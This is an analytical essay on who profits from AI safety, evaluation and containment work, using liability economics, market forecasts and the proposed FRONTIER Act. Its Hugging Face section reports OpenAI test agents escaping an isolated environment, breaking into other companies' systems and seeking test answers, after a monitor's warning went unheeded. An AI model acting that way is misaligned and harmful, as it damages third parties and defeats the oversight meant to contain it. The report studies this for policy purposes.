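# Who captures the economic value of AI safety and containment work

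## The claim that safety work will pay in proportion to the risk it manages

Safety and containment work makes harm by an AI system less likely or less severe. It includes testing a model before release, monitoring it in use, limiting who can access it, and isolating it so that a failure cannot spread. Developers, the companies that train AI models, do much of this work themselves. Vendors sell it to developers and to deployers, the businesses that use AI in their own operations. Some investors and founders expect the firms that do this work to earn returns in proportion to the risk they manage.

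The weak form of the expectation that safety work will pay is that some of it is profitable, which one successful company is enough to establish. The strong form is that returns scale with risk, so a firm that removes ten times as much danger can expect roughly ten times the reward.

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to approve payments, and each year the agent has a 2% chance of making an error that costs the bank $100 million. A monitoring tool cuts that chance to 1%. The tool's social value, V, is the reduction in probability multiplied by the size of the harm, whoever would have suffered it. Here V is 0.01 × $100 million, or $1 million a year. If the vendor charges $200,000 a year, its captured share (revenue divided by V) is 20%, and the bank keeps the other $800,000. Strictly defined, value capture is smaller, because it counts only the vendor's profit.

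Suppose a screening system lowers the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic by one in ten thousand, and the pandemic would cost the world $10 trillion. V is then $1 billion a year. For the strong form to hold, the captured share must stay near 20%, so the screening firm must collect about $200 million a year. The bank had an obvious reason to pay because the losses were its own, but it is much harder to identify who would pay the screening firm.

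An investor who believes the strong form should look for the largest risk and fund whoever can reduce it, while one who believes only the weak form should look for a customer with a budget, and may find the best returns in a modest risk. If the strong form is true, private capital will move towards the gravest dangers without government help. If only the weak form is true, the safety industry could boom while catastrophic risk is almost entirely neglected, and a minister could learn little about that neglect from the industry's sales figures.

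### Who does the work

Most people who study the safety of the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. Michael Dempsey writes in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* that the majority are at two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn lists young companies outside the developers that sell evaluations, monitoring, security and insurance, including Apollo Research, where he works. Non-profits and state institutes do much of the remaining safety work, usually without charging for it.

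| Who | Typical work | Examples | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | Training models to behave well, testing them before release, restricting dangerous uses | OpenAI, Anthropic | The developer's revenue and investors |
| Tool vendors | Monitoring agents, attacking models to find weaknesses, tools for seeing how a model works inside | Goodfire, Gray Swan | Developers and deployers |
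| Evaluators | Testing a model for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour | Apollo Research, Irregular | Developers' fees, sometimes grants |
| Insurers | Setting standards for AI agents and covering losses | AI Underwriting Company, Armilla | Premiums |
| Non-profits | Research and testing, mostly for publication | METR, Redwood Research, FAR.AI | Donors |
| State institutes | Testing models, publishing guidance | The UK and Singapore institutes | Taxpayers |

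Apollo Research now sells tools for monitoring coding agents alongside its research. Investors are also interested in containment in the literal sense. *Fifty Years Requests for Startups*, an investor's list of companies it would like to fund, includes data centres secure enough to resist model theft and a "space airlock" that would give outsiders controlled access to study a model.

### The case its holders make

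Geoff Ralston's *How profits can drive AI safety* gives the best-known version of the argument. Ralston was president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator until 2022 and then founded the Safe AI Fund, which invests in safety companies. He proposes to "make safety profitable". He writes that some five billion passengers a year board aircraft without a second thought because decades of safety work earned their trust, and that air travel could not have grown without it. Cybersecurity, his closer parallel, is now a $300 billion industry, and he thinks it made the internet economy possible rather than slowing it down. He expects AI to enter nearly every part of life, which makes the potential for harm vast, and he calls that danger "a massive opportunity" for the right founders.

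That last step comes close to the strong form, but the analogies support something weaker. Aviation is evidence that safety enlarges a whole industry, but it doesn't show whether the gain went to passengers, airlines or the makers of safer parts. The cybersecurity figure is total sales, which can't be turned into a captured share without an estimate of the losses those sales prevented. In Ralston's own portfolio, Lucid Computing sells cryptographic proof of where an AI system is running, the AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for agents, and Chimera Cybersecurity defends small businesses from attack. Each has a customer with a private reason to pay. Ralston's list of what SAIF wanted to fund, in *Accelerating Safely*, was wider and included early warning of new pathogens and better tools for negotiating treaties, which have less obvious buyers.

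Hobbhahn comes closest to stating the strong form of this claim, as a prediction about market size. He reasons that as AI systems take over more of the economy, the people overseeing them will need tools to keep them safe. IT security accounts for about 5–10% of global IT spending. If AI safety takes a similar share of AI spending, and AI does most of the economy's work, then the potential market is "some meaningful percentage of the entire economy".

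In this argument, though, safety budgets are a percentage of spending, so they grow with the amount of work AI does rather than with the risk. A company might pay the same to monitor an agent that files invoices as to monitor one that orders laboratory materials, though a failure of the second could do far more damage. Hobbhahn has a separate answer that does not require returns to track risk. He thinks companies will pay now for tools that stop an agent from leaking secrets, and that the same monitoring and access controls should help against a future system that works against its operators. Everyday customers would then finance protection against extreme dangers as a by-product. He admits that much depends on how far the methods carry over, that many parts of safety gain nothing from having to be profitable, and that a company can be "pulled sideways" towards short-term revenue.

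*Why AI Safety Should Be For Profit*, another essay urging more safety start-ups, argues that companies rarely act on safety out of ethics, but do act when lawsuits, fines or nervous investors make unsafe products expensive. In cybersecurity, firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks grew up to prevent breaches once breaches became costly. The essay argues that AI safety should follow the same path, and faster if policy adds legal pressure. It also argues that philanthropic funding is fragile. When the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022, a programme that had granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in six months ended with it.

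An older essay by the research organisation Apart, *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, compared more than $67 billion a year of investment in AI with $250 million for AI safety. Apart interpreted the gap as room for a commercial market. A commenter objected that the larger figure already included a good deal of spending on security, reliability and monitoring, and the reply conceded the point. The gap could also mean that nobody wants to buy, rather than that investors have overlooked a market.

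Seldon Labs, a for-profit accelerator for AI security and assurance companies, reports that the teams in its first group together raised more than $10 million and won contracts with the developers xAI and Anthropic. This is decent evidence that safety work has customers, though money raised from investors is not profit. Seldon lists drift away from safety-critical problems among the likelier ways its programme could fail.

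### The $276 billion forecast

The largest forecast in the debate comes from Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco investment firm. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) used it in *Assuring growth*, a briefing for the British think tank the Social Market Foundation, to urge the UK government to support "AI assurance technology". Assurance usually means evaluation, audit and certification that give others evidence about a system's safety. Juniper uses a much broader definition.

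1. **Scope.** The category has five parts: techniques for aligning AI systems with their developers' goals, security for AI systems and the hardware they run on, auditing tools, risk-management tools, and digital authentication such as watermarks and identity tags for AI agents. It includes technologies that do not exist yet. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways contrast it with the UK government's own list of assurance techniques, which covers only methods already in use.
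2. **Starting point.** Juniper put the market at $1.6 billion in 2023.
3. **Growth.** Its model ends at $276 billion in 2030. That is a 172-fold rise in seven years, or about 109% a year, so the market has to more than double every year without a pause.
4. **Source of demand.** Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways expect rules to create much of it. Their parallel is climate technology, where national emissions standards drew in investment, and they cite the EU AI Act, which obliges providers of the riskiest models to run evaluations and secure their systems.

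The briefing gives the start and end of Juniper's model but not the steps between them, so the most important assumption has to be inferred from the total. Software Strategies Blog (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the world will spend $4.7 trillion on AI in 2029. A $276 billion assurance market would be about 6% of that, which is close to the bottom of Hobbhahn's range for IT security. Whatever method Juniper used, its total is plausible only if AI assurance reaches, within seven years, roughly the share of AI budgets that security took decades to reach in IT budgets.

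Other forecasters use narrower definitions and give far smaller totals for the same year. ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* reports an estimate by the research firm Dell'Oro that products protecting AI systems will be worth nearly $8 billion. The consultancy Forrester, in *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* (CAGR is the compound annual growth rate), expects spending of $15.8 billion on software that helps companies govern their AI, or 7% of spending on AI software. That percentage is slightly higher than the 6% above, but Forrester's total is about one-seventeenth of Juniper's because it is a share of software spending alone, which excludes chips and data centres. Forrester's figures imply that the world will spend around $226 billion on AI software in 2030, less than Juniper expects it to spend on assurance.

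The expected push from regulation has also weakened. In 2024 Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways could cite a US executive order on AI as well as the EU Act. Dempsey, writing later, notes that the US has revoked the order and that the EU has moved compliance deadlines to 2027–2028. Juniper also stands to gain from a high estimate, because it invests only in AI assurance, according to DNV, a certification company that has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund. The $276 billion figure could still prove right, but it would measure what regulators had required and companies had bought, and the strong form of the claim needs those purchases to match the size of the risks. The briefing describes demand for some of the technologies as weak and proposes £60 million of public money to get them started, which would be hard to explain if the risk were already attracting capital.

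### Doubts, including Ralston's own

Dempsey thinks the commercial bet on safety has already failed once. Safety "lost the market", he says, because users disliked models that preached at them, faster developers won customers, and safety teams came to look like a tax on the product. He still argues that safety will last only if it is built into the price, through certification of business deployments, service contracts, and liability when an autonomous system fails. He and Ralston therefore agree that safety should be priced in, but disagree about whether markets are heading there by themselves. Wahl (2026), who writes for the AI insurer Armilla and so has reason to talk the market up, says in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* that demand for outside assurance remains well below where it needs to be.

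Another objection is that the market will pay to solve some safety problems and not others. *Why AI Safety Should Be For Profit* quotes Kat Woods, a critic of for-profit safety work, as saying that customers want to improve their own lives and seldom care whether a purchase improves the world. In *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the Cooperative AI Foundation says market forces will deal with some of the risks from many AI agents interacting, while others will "fall through the gaps". Its grants are for the latter.

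Ralston concedes most of this. He writes that existential threats from misaligned systems, authoritarian rule entrenched by surveillance, and a society that can no longer agree on what is real are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions", and that they call for public investment and international cooperation. This is compatible with the weak form but nearly defeats the strong form, under which these risks, the largest on his list, ought to be the most lucrative to manage. His later choices also weigh against the strong form. TIME's *Geoff Ralston* (2026) recounts that SAIF has now backed nearly 30 companies, but that his team grew "a little less optimistic" that they were making a difference and turned more towards catastrophic risks. In 2026 he started a non-profit to help develop a plan for defending against engineered pathogens, which calls for $2.5 billion from philanthropists.

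### Why value and revenue come apart

Four ideas from economics explain how safety work can be very valuable yet earn little, and what can bring its earnings closer to its value.

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. In the winter of 2025–26, users of X prompted Grok, xAI's chatbot, to create sexualised images of real people. *Why AI Safety Should Be For Profit* reports that Grok produced more than 4.4 million images in nine days, including 1.8 million sexualised depictions of women. The women had not bought anything or agreed to the images. Better safeguards would have been worth a lot to them, but they had no contract with xAI through which to pay for any.

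A *public good* is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. Published safety knowledge is often a public good. A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs) and interruptibility. Any company in the world can follow all ten without paying Singapore, which is good for safety but would not sustain a business.

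*Liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, can make a company pay for an externality and so give it a reason to buy prevention. Families of young users filed several wrongful-death suits against Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, and the company agreed to settle. It announced new safety features only after they sued.

*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. A retailer whose insurance covers refunds its chatbot promises by mistake has less reason to test the chatbot before customers use it. The insurer can restore some of that incentive by making the retailer pay the first part of every claim.

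## How much of an avoided harm can turn into revenue

The bank in the earlier example paid for a monitoring tool because the losses it prevented were the bank's own. Much of the harm that people fear from advanced AI would fall on outsiders, and a company has a financial reason to prevent it only so far as those losses come back to the company. A short formula keeps track of how much does:

**revenue = b × (c × i × V + U)**

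It is an accounting device made for this report, but its most important term, i, comes from an established model in the economics of accident law.

- **V** is the social value of the safety work, as in the earlier examples.
- **i** is the share of the loss that the buyer would itself bear.
- **c** is the part of the risk reduction that the buyer believes. Buyers often cannot check the quality of safety work, so c is usually below 1.
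- **U** is what the buyer gains from sales that it could not have made without proof of safety.
- **b** is the seller's share of what the work is worth to the buyer, after bargaining and competition.

For the bank, i was 1 and U was 0, so the vendor's 20% was b × c. For example, a bank that believed half of the promised improvement and paid 40% of the value it believed in would pay the vendor 20%.

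The formula covers only financial motives. A developer whose staff care about safety may pay for more of it than the formula implies.

### Why the buyer's assets set a ceiling

A company that owes more in damages than it can pay is judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects its behaviour. He points out that someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses no more than if they had caused $30,000 of damage, because either would take everything they have. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and might spend too little on making it safe, because the utility can lose only the $100 million.

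In Shavell's model, a possible injurer spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × L, where L is the loss from an accident. Under strict liability, the injurer must pay for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. But if its assets, A, are less than L, it can pay at most A, so a risk-neutral injurer minimises x + p(x) × A instead. It therefore takes less care than is best for society, and none at all if its assets are small enough.

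The term i follows from this. A company that causes a loss L bears all of it if it has enough assets, and otherwise bears only A out of L, so its share is min(A, L)/L. Victims do not always succeed in making a company pay, so that share has to be multiplied by d, the chance that somebody holds the company to account:

**i = d × min(A, L)/L**

For a large company, A is closer to the market value of the business than to its cash, because shareholders would lose the full value of their shares if a court judgment bankrupted the company.

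Suppose an AI developer with $10 billion in assets buys safety work that cuts its yearly risk of causing a $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm avoided, V, is 0.005 × $50 billion, or $250 million a year. If the victims are certain to sue and win (d = 1), the developer would pay $10 billion of the $50 billion in damage (i = 0.2), so the work saves it $50 million a year in expected payments. If the developer believes only half of the promised improvement, it values the work at $25 million. If the seller gets 30% of that, and proof of safety brings the developer no extra sales, the seller's revenue is $7.5 million a year, or 3% of V.

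If the damage is $5 trillion and nothing else changes, V rises a hundredfold, to $25 billion a year. The developer still has only $10 billion to lose, so i falls to 0.002 and the seller still earns $7.5 million, now 0.03% of V.

| Damage if the disaster happens (L) | Social value per year (V) | Share the buyer bears (i) | Seller's revenue | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 million | 1 | $750,000 | 15% |
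| $10 billion | $50 million | 1 | $7.5 million | 15% |
| $50 billion | $250 million | 0.2 | $7.5 million | 3% |
| $5 trillion | $25 billion | 0.002 | $7.5 million | 0.03% |

Revenue grows in proportion to the damage up to $10 billion, as the strong form of the claim requires, and stays constant beyond that. V is the fall in probability multiplied by L, and once L exceeds A, i equals d × A / L. The L cancels, so i × V equals d × (fall in probability) × A, which does not depend on the size of the disaster.

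The seller's revenue still depends on how far the probability of harm falls, so the strong form holds in one respect. If the same seller could cut a yearly risk from 20% to 10%, the developer's expected saving would be twenty times as large and the seller would earn $150 million. Sellers can therefore expect to earn well from preventing harms that are frequent and small enough for the buyer to pay for. They earn far less, relative to the damage avoided, from preventing rare harms that exceed what any buyer owns, which make up most of the catastrophic risk.

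The pandemic example from the previous section shows how large the shortfall can be. The screening system was worth $1 billion a year, and under the strong form, its seller had to collect about $200 million. If the buyer is a company worth $50 billion and b × c is 0.2, as it was for the bank, the seller collects only $1 million.

The ceiling also affects which customers a vendor will pursue. Suppose two companies each run a model that could do $5 trillion of damage, but one company is worth $200 billion and the other is a start-up worth $100 million. With the other numbers as before, the same safety work would have a social value of $25 billion in both cases, but it would bring in $150 million a year from the large company and $75,000 from the start-up. A vendor motivated by revenue would therefore have little reason to pursue the start-up.

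### Fault, containment and hidden assets

Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it was careless. In the example, the safety work was worth $50 million a year to the developer under strict liability, because it halved an expected payment of $100 million. If a court would instead treat buying the work as proper care, the developer would escape liability completely, and the work would be worth the whole $100 million. This doubles the most the seller could charge, but the amount is still proportional to the developer's assets and does not change when the damage rises from $50 billion to $5 trillion.

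Even the doubling may not last, because a careless company can defend itself by showing that the accident would have happened anyway, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. In the example, half of the disasters would have happened even with the safety work. If the developer can avoid paying for those, the work is again worth $50 million to it.

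They also separate precautions that make an accident less likely from precautions that make it smaller, which matters for containment. Suppose a developer with $10 billion faces a 1% yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster, and isolating its systems would limit the damage to $50 billion. The isolation lowers the world's expected loss by $49.5 billion a year, but the developer gains nothing from it, because either a $50 billion or a $5 trillion judgment would bankrupt it. It has a financial reason to buy containment only if that would bring the damage below $10 billion. The formula therefore overestimates the revenue from this kind of work, since it predicts some revenue for the seller whenever V is positive.

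Companies also have some control over A. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that an injurer may try to become judgment-proof by keeping few assets or by making them expensive for a plaintiff to seize. An AI developer could do this by placing its riskiest experiments in a thinly funded subsidiary. Legal caps on damages can have the same effect. For example, the US Oil Pollution Act limits an onshore facility's liability for an oil spill to $350 million.

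Governments can counter this by making companies prove that they hold enough assets or insurance before they engage in a dangerous activity. Shavell (2005) considered such rules in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. They may improve both companies' decisions about whether to engage in the activity and their efforts to reduce risk, but they can also shut out companies that have little money and would have done more good than harm. Few companies will buy enough insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on damages he would never have paid.

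### When proof of safety is worth more than the safety

U has no such ceiling, because it doesn't depend on the size of the harm. For example, suppose a small company sells an AI agent for booking hospital appointments. The worst likely failure would cost $2 million, and a safety audit cuts its yearly probability from 1% to 0.5%, so V is $10,000 a year. But several hospitals refuse to buy any agent without an audit, and their contracts would bring the company $4 million a year in profit. If the auditor gets 30% of that, it earns $1.2 million a year, or 120 times the social value of its work.

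Some safety businesses can therefore do very well where the risk is small. This supports the weak form of the claim and further undermines the strong form, since the auditor's income depends on how much its customer wants to sell and how strict the hospitals are. The hospitals may even be asking about the wrong danger, and the audit is worth the same $4 million to the company if it measures something that hardly matters.

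U is also the most likely way for private money to reach risks that no company could pay for. If a government barred a developer from training or selling its models until it had proved them safe, the proof would be worth as much as the business the ban was blocking. Such a ban is less remote than it was. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Florida's attorney general asked a court in September 2026 to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. If a court granted such an order and required proof of safety before lifting it, OpenAI would have a reason to pay for that proof regardless of what victims could recover. The amount would still depend on the size of OpenAI's business rather than the size of the danger.

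### What AI companies have had to answer for

In the worked example, the victims were certain to win. If only one harm in ten led to a payment, d would be 0.1 and the seller's revenue would fall from $7.5 million to $750,000. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the problem of the disappearing defendant. The causes they list include losses too small to cover a lawyer's fee, harms whose cause stays hidden for years, and time limits for suing that run out.

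AI makes it more likely that harm will go uncompensated. If an agent wastes an hour of time for each of ten million people, and an hour is worth $20, it does $200 million of damage, but each person's loss is too small to justify a claim. A person wrongly rejected by a hiring model may never learn that a model was involved. Harm from false information spread through thousands of chatbot conversations is even harder to trace, because no victim can show which conversation caused it.

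The usual remedy for a low d is to raise the award. If one harm in ten leads to a payment, courts could set each award at ten times the damage. A company with $10 billion can pay the resulting $5 billion for a $500 million harm, so on average it faces the full cost of the harm it causes. Raising the award has no effect if the harm is $50 billion, because the company could not have paid even the original sum.

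Copyright disputes over training data are a separate matter, since safety work on a model would not have prevented them. For harm done by AI systems themselves, the public record so far has many more claims than payments. The families who sued Character.AI got a settlement, but OpenAI is still fighting many more cases. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT to children and other users, in what the Florida Attorney General's office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes as the first suit against the company led by a US state. By mid-November at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT, according to an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report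 violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a school shooting, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). These cases are not enough to put a number on d, so a developer deciding today how much safety work to buy has to guess how they will end.

State suits help with diffuse harm because an attorney general can sue on behalf of people who would never have sued for themselves. California's AB 316 also prevents a company from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own. That should raise d somewhat, though a victim still has to discover who caused the harm and prove the loss.

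### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking, to measure their full ability. The case is useful because it was a clear failure of containment and both companies published accounts of it.

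The direct losses were modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company's later reconstruction, summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets.

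Hugging Face bore most of the cost of cleaning up. Its staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. As a precaution, it advised its users, who number more than 18 million according to Scripps News' *Nvidia to spend billions on Hugging Face*, to replace their access tokens and check their accounts. If one in a hundred of them spent ten minutes on this, they lost a total of 30,000 hours, worth $1.5 million at $50 an hour. Probably none of them will seek compensation from OpenAI.

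OpenAI (2026) said that its models also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that one belonged to a customer of the cloud platform Modal.

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it said it did not know which model had driven the attack. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. If OpenAI had been less forthcoming, Hugging Face might have had a detailed record of the attack but nobody to sue, and d would have been close to zero.

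In its announcement, OpenAI offered Hugging Face help with the investigation and access to its most capable cybersecurity models, but did not mention compensation. Instead of cash, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for a full record of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to build new defences (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). OpenAI had agreed to neither request when he made them public in late July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*).

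In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, ten times what Delangue had asked for. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that the programme offers AI tools, training and technical help, first to operators of essential services in the United States. The programme may do a lot of good, but it is not compensation for the breach, and part of it provides OpenAI's own products to organisations that could become paying customers.

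Hugging Face's owners don't seem to have lost much either. In the same week, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, including up to $1 billion to retain its staff. Investors had valued it at $4.5 billion three years earlier, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia buys AI platform Hugging Face*. The price might have been higher without the breach, but that would be hard to prove in court.

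The outside firms that earned money from the safety work came in after the damage. Hugging Face paid forensic specialists, and OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of events. Hugging Face's own staff did much of the detection and analysis with the help of AI. They first tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards blocked their requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, on their own machines. Its developer, Z.ai, would have earned no usage fee, although Hugging Face says the job took hours instead of the usual days.

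Lawsuits came in the autumn, but Hugging Face has not filed one. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission, and that it does not seek damages. LASST had to claim an injury of its own to be allowed to sue, and it argues that the breach forced it to divert staff and money. Its complaint, as Lotz quotes it, accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", which is close to how an economist would describe a low i. OpenAI says the case is without merit.

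California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants the company to restore money that people and organisations lost, give up any profits from the practices the state objects to, and pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of those as one violation, the penalties would come to more than $200,000 per defendant. If it instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recorded during the attack, they would come to about $44 million per defendant. Neither figure depends on how much harm the agents did. The allegations have not been tested in court. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every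 major AI lab has identified, and Anthropic and Meta did report similar break-ins by their own models within weeks of OpenAI's.

Agents that can get into a company's production servers could do far more damage than copying a few datasets, and most of the value of better containment lies in preventing that worse breach. Courts are badly placed to deal with harm that was prevented, because nobody can sue over a breach until it happens.

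OpenAI has still slowed its research to tighten its controls and hired investigators, and it now has lawyers in several courts. These consequences give it a reason to contain its models better, but they do not necessarily create a sale for anyone. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On-call staff investigated and decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI would have lost some research time by stopping it, and no vendor would have earned anything.

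## Selling evaluation and certification of AI systems

Evaluators and certifiers sell outside opinions on AI systems for people who cannot examine the systems themselves. By contrast, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's own staff decided what it meant. In the formula from the previous section, an outside opinion can raise c, the buyer's belief in a safety improvement, and create U, the gains that depend on proof of safety.

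### One engagement from contract to report

Assurance contracts are usually private, and the fullest public description of one is in a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would make the largest AI developers hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to check developers against safety goals. This would apply to companies that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

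The developer picks the independent verification organization (IVO) and signs the contract. It must then promptly give the assessors access to staff, systems and unredacted records. It may impose security and confidentiality rules if they are narrowly drawn to protect its trade secrets. The assessors must describe any significant limits on their access in their report.

The assessors judge whether the developer's written safety framework, governance, monitoring and response to known dangers are together good enough to prevent a catastrophe. They do not certify individual models. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident, involving a model in specified ways, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The assessment also covers models the developer uses only internally, which would have been relevant at OpenAI, where the breach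 began in an internal test.

To pass, a developer must reduce a model's risks enough that its expected benefits outweigh them. This is an odd standard for a safety tester to apply, because it depends partly on how useful the model is. Two competent independent verification organizations (IVOs) could agree on every danger and still reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about the benefits.

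The IVO produces a signed report at least every six months. The report lists the methods used, the weaknesses found and the corrections needed, and the lead assessor certifies that it omits nothing material. The IVO must send it to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate a gentler version. The developer has 14 days to describe its fixes, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether they are adequate. If the assessors find an imminent catastrophic risk, they have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

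Federal officials would rely on the report most directly. State attorneys general could opt in to receive it, and everyone else could read a redacted copy on the developer's website. An investor in the developer or a hospital choosing an AI supplier could not verify that copy.

The bill sets no price. Suppose an IVO assigns twelve specialists full-time to one developer, at a cost of $700,000 each a year. The total of $8.4 million a year is about a quarter of 1% of what the smallest covered developer spends on AI. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act estimated that outside verification of a typical high-risk system, priced at around €170,000, would cost its supplier between €3,000 and €7,500, or 2–4% of the system's price. Verification is therefore a heavier burden on the small supplier, whose system can do far less damage.

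### What the market figures count

The best-known national estimate comes from *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in November 2024. Officials and the consultancy Frontier Economics estimated that 524 firms in the UK sold AI assurance and earned just over £1 billion a year from it. They thought the market could reach £6.5 billion by 2035, growing about 18.5% a year. DSIT published that projection alongside a plan to increase supply and demand, so it describes how the market might grow with government help.

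DSIT's £1 billion figure covers tools and techniques that "measure, evaluate, communicate and mitigate" AI risks, so it includes some work that reduces risk as well as work that reports on it. Only 84 of the firms, or 16%, specialise in assurance. The other 440 include consultancies and AI developers that sell it alongside their main business. The headline figures don't show how revenue is split between the two groups. If every firm earned the average of about £1.9 million, specialists would receive around £160 million and the rest would go to companies that mainly do something else. The specialists' actual share could be smaller, since a large consultancy can sell an AI review to thousands of existing clients, while a start-up has to find each client.

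Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecasts that companies will spend $492 million on AI governance platforms in 2026 and more than $1 billion in 2030. Deployers run this software themselves to list every AI system in the company, watch for misuse, enforce policies automatically and collect the documents that a regulator might ask for. A company that buys a platform is mostly checking itself, so the $492 million is a poor measure of demand for outside testers.

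In a Gartner survey of 360 organisations, those using such platforms were 3.4 times as likely to govern AI highly effectively. The software may not have caused the difference, because companies that already take governance seriously are the most likely to buy it. Gartner's $1 billion forecast for 2030 is about one-sixteenth of Forrester's forecast for AI governance software.

Frontier developers make up a small part of this market, though their systems could do the most harm. If eight companies met the FRONTIER Act's thresholds and each paid $8.4 million a year, as in the illustration above, their IVOs would collect a total of about $67 million a year. That is about a seventh of what Gartner expects companies to spend on governance platforms this year.

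### Why buyers cannot tell a good test from a bad one

Economists call a service a credence good if the customer cannot judge its quality even after buying it. A dentist's advice to remove a tooth is an example, because a patient who follows it may never learn whether the tooth could have been saved. The idea goes back to Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973).

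AI assurance is a credence good, meaning that almost no one who relies on it can judge its quality, even afterward. If an evaluator reports that a model cannot help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and no attack follows, the evaluator may have tested thoroughly or may have tested badly and been lucky. An outsider could find out only by repeating the work with the same access to the model.

A hospital that relies on an evaluation of an AI system has trouble telling a strict report from a lenient one. This would matter less if the hospital hired the evaluator, because it would want an honest answer. Usually the company being evaluated does the hiring, and it often wants a pass. A strict evaluator therefore cannot charge more for its strictness, and it loses clients.

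Reputation is the standard defence against this, and it can work. Suppose an evaluator makes $400,000 a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If it fails the developer's model, it loses that $2 million. If it passes an unsafe model and the mistake comes to light, it could lose its whole business, worth $30 million. A purely self-interested evaluator would fail the model only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 2/30, or about 7%.

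If a customer-service chatbot invents refunds, customers will expose the fault within weeks, so the evaluator has good reason to be strict. But a fault that gives a model a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year has only about a 0.5% chance of being exposed over five years. The expected damage to the evaluator's reputation is then $150,000, compared with the $2 million it would lose by being honest. Reputation is therefore the weakest incentive for honesty when the risk is a rare disaster. Many evaluators care about more than money, and some, including METR, take no fees from the developers they evaluate, but we can't count on a market to select for such evaluators.

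### The Gujarat audit experiment

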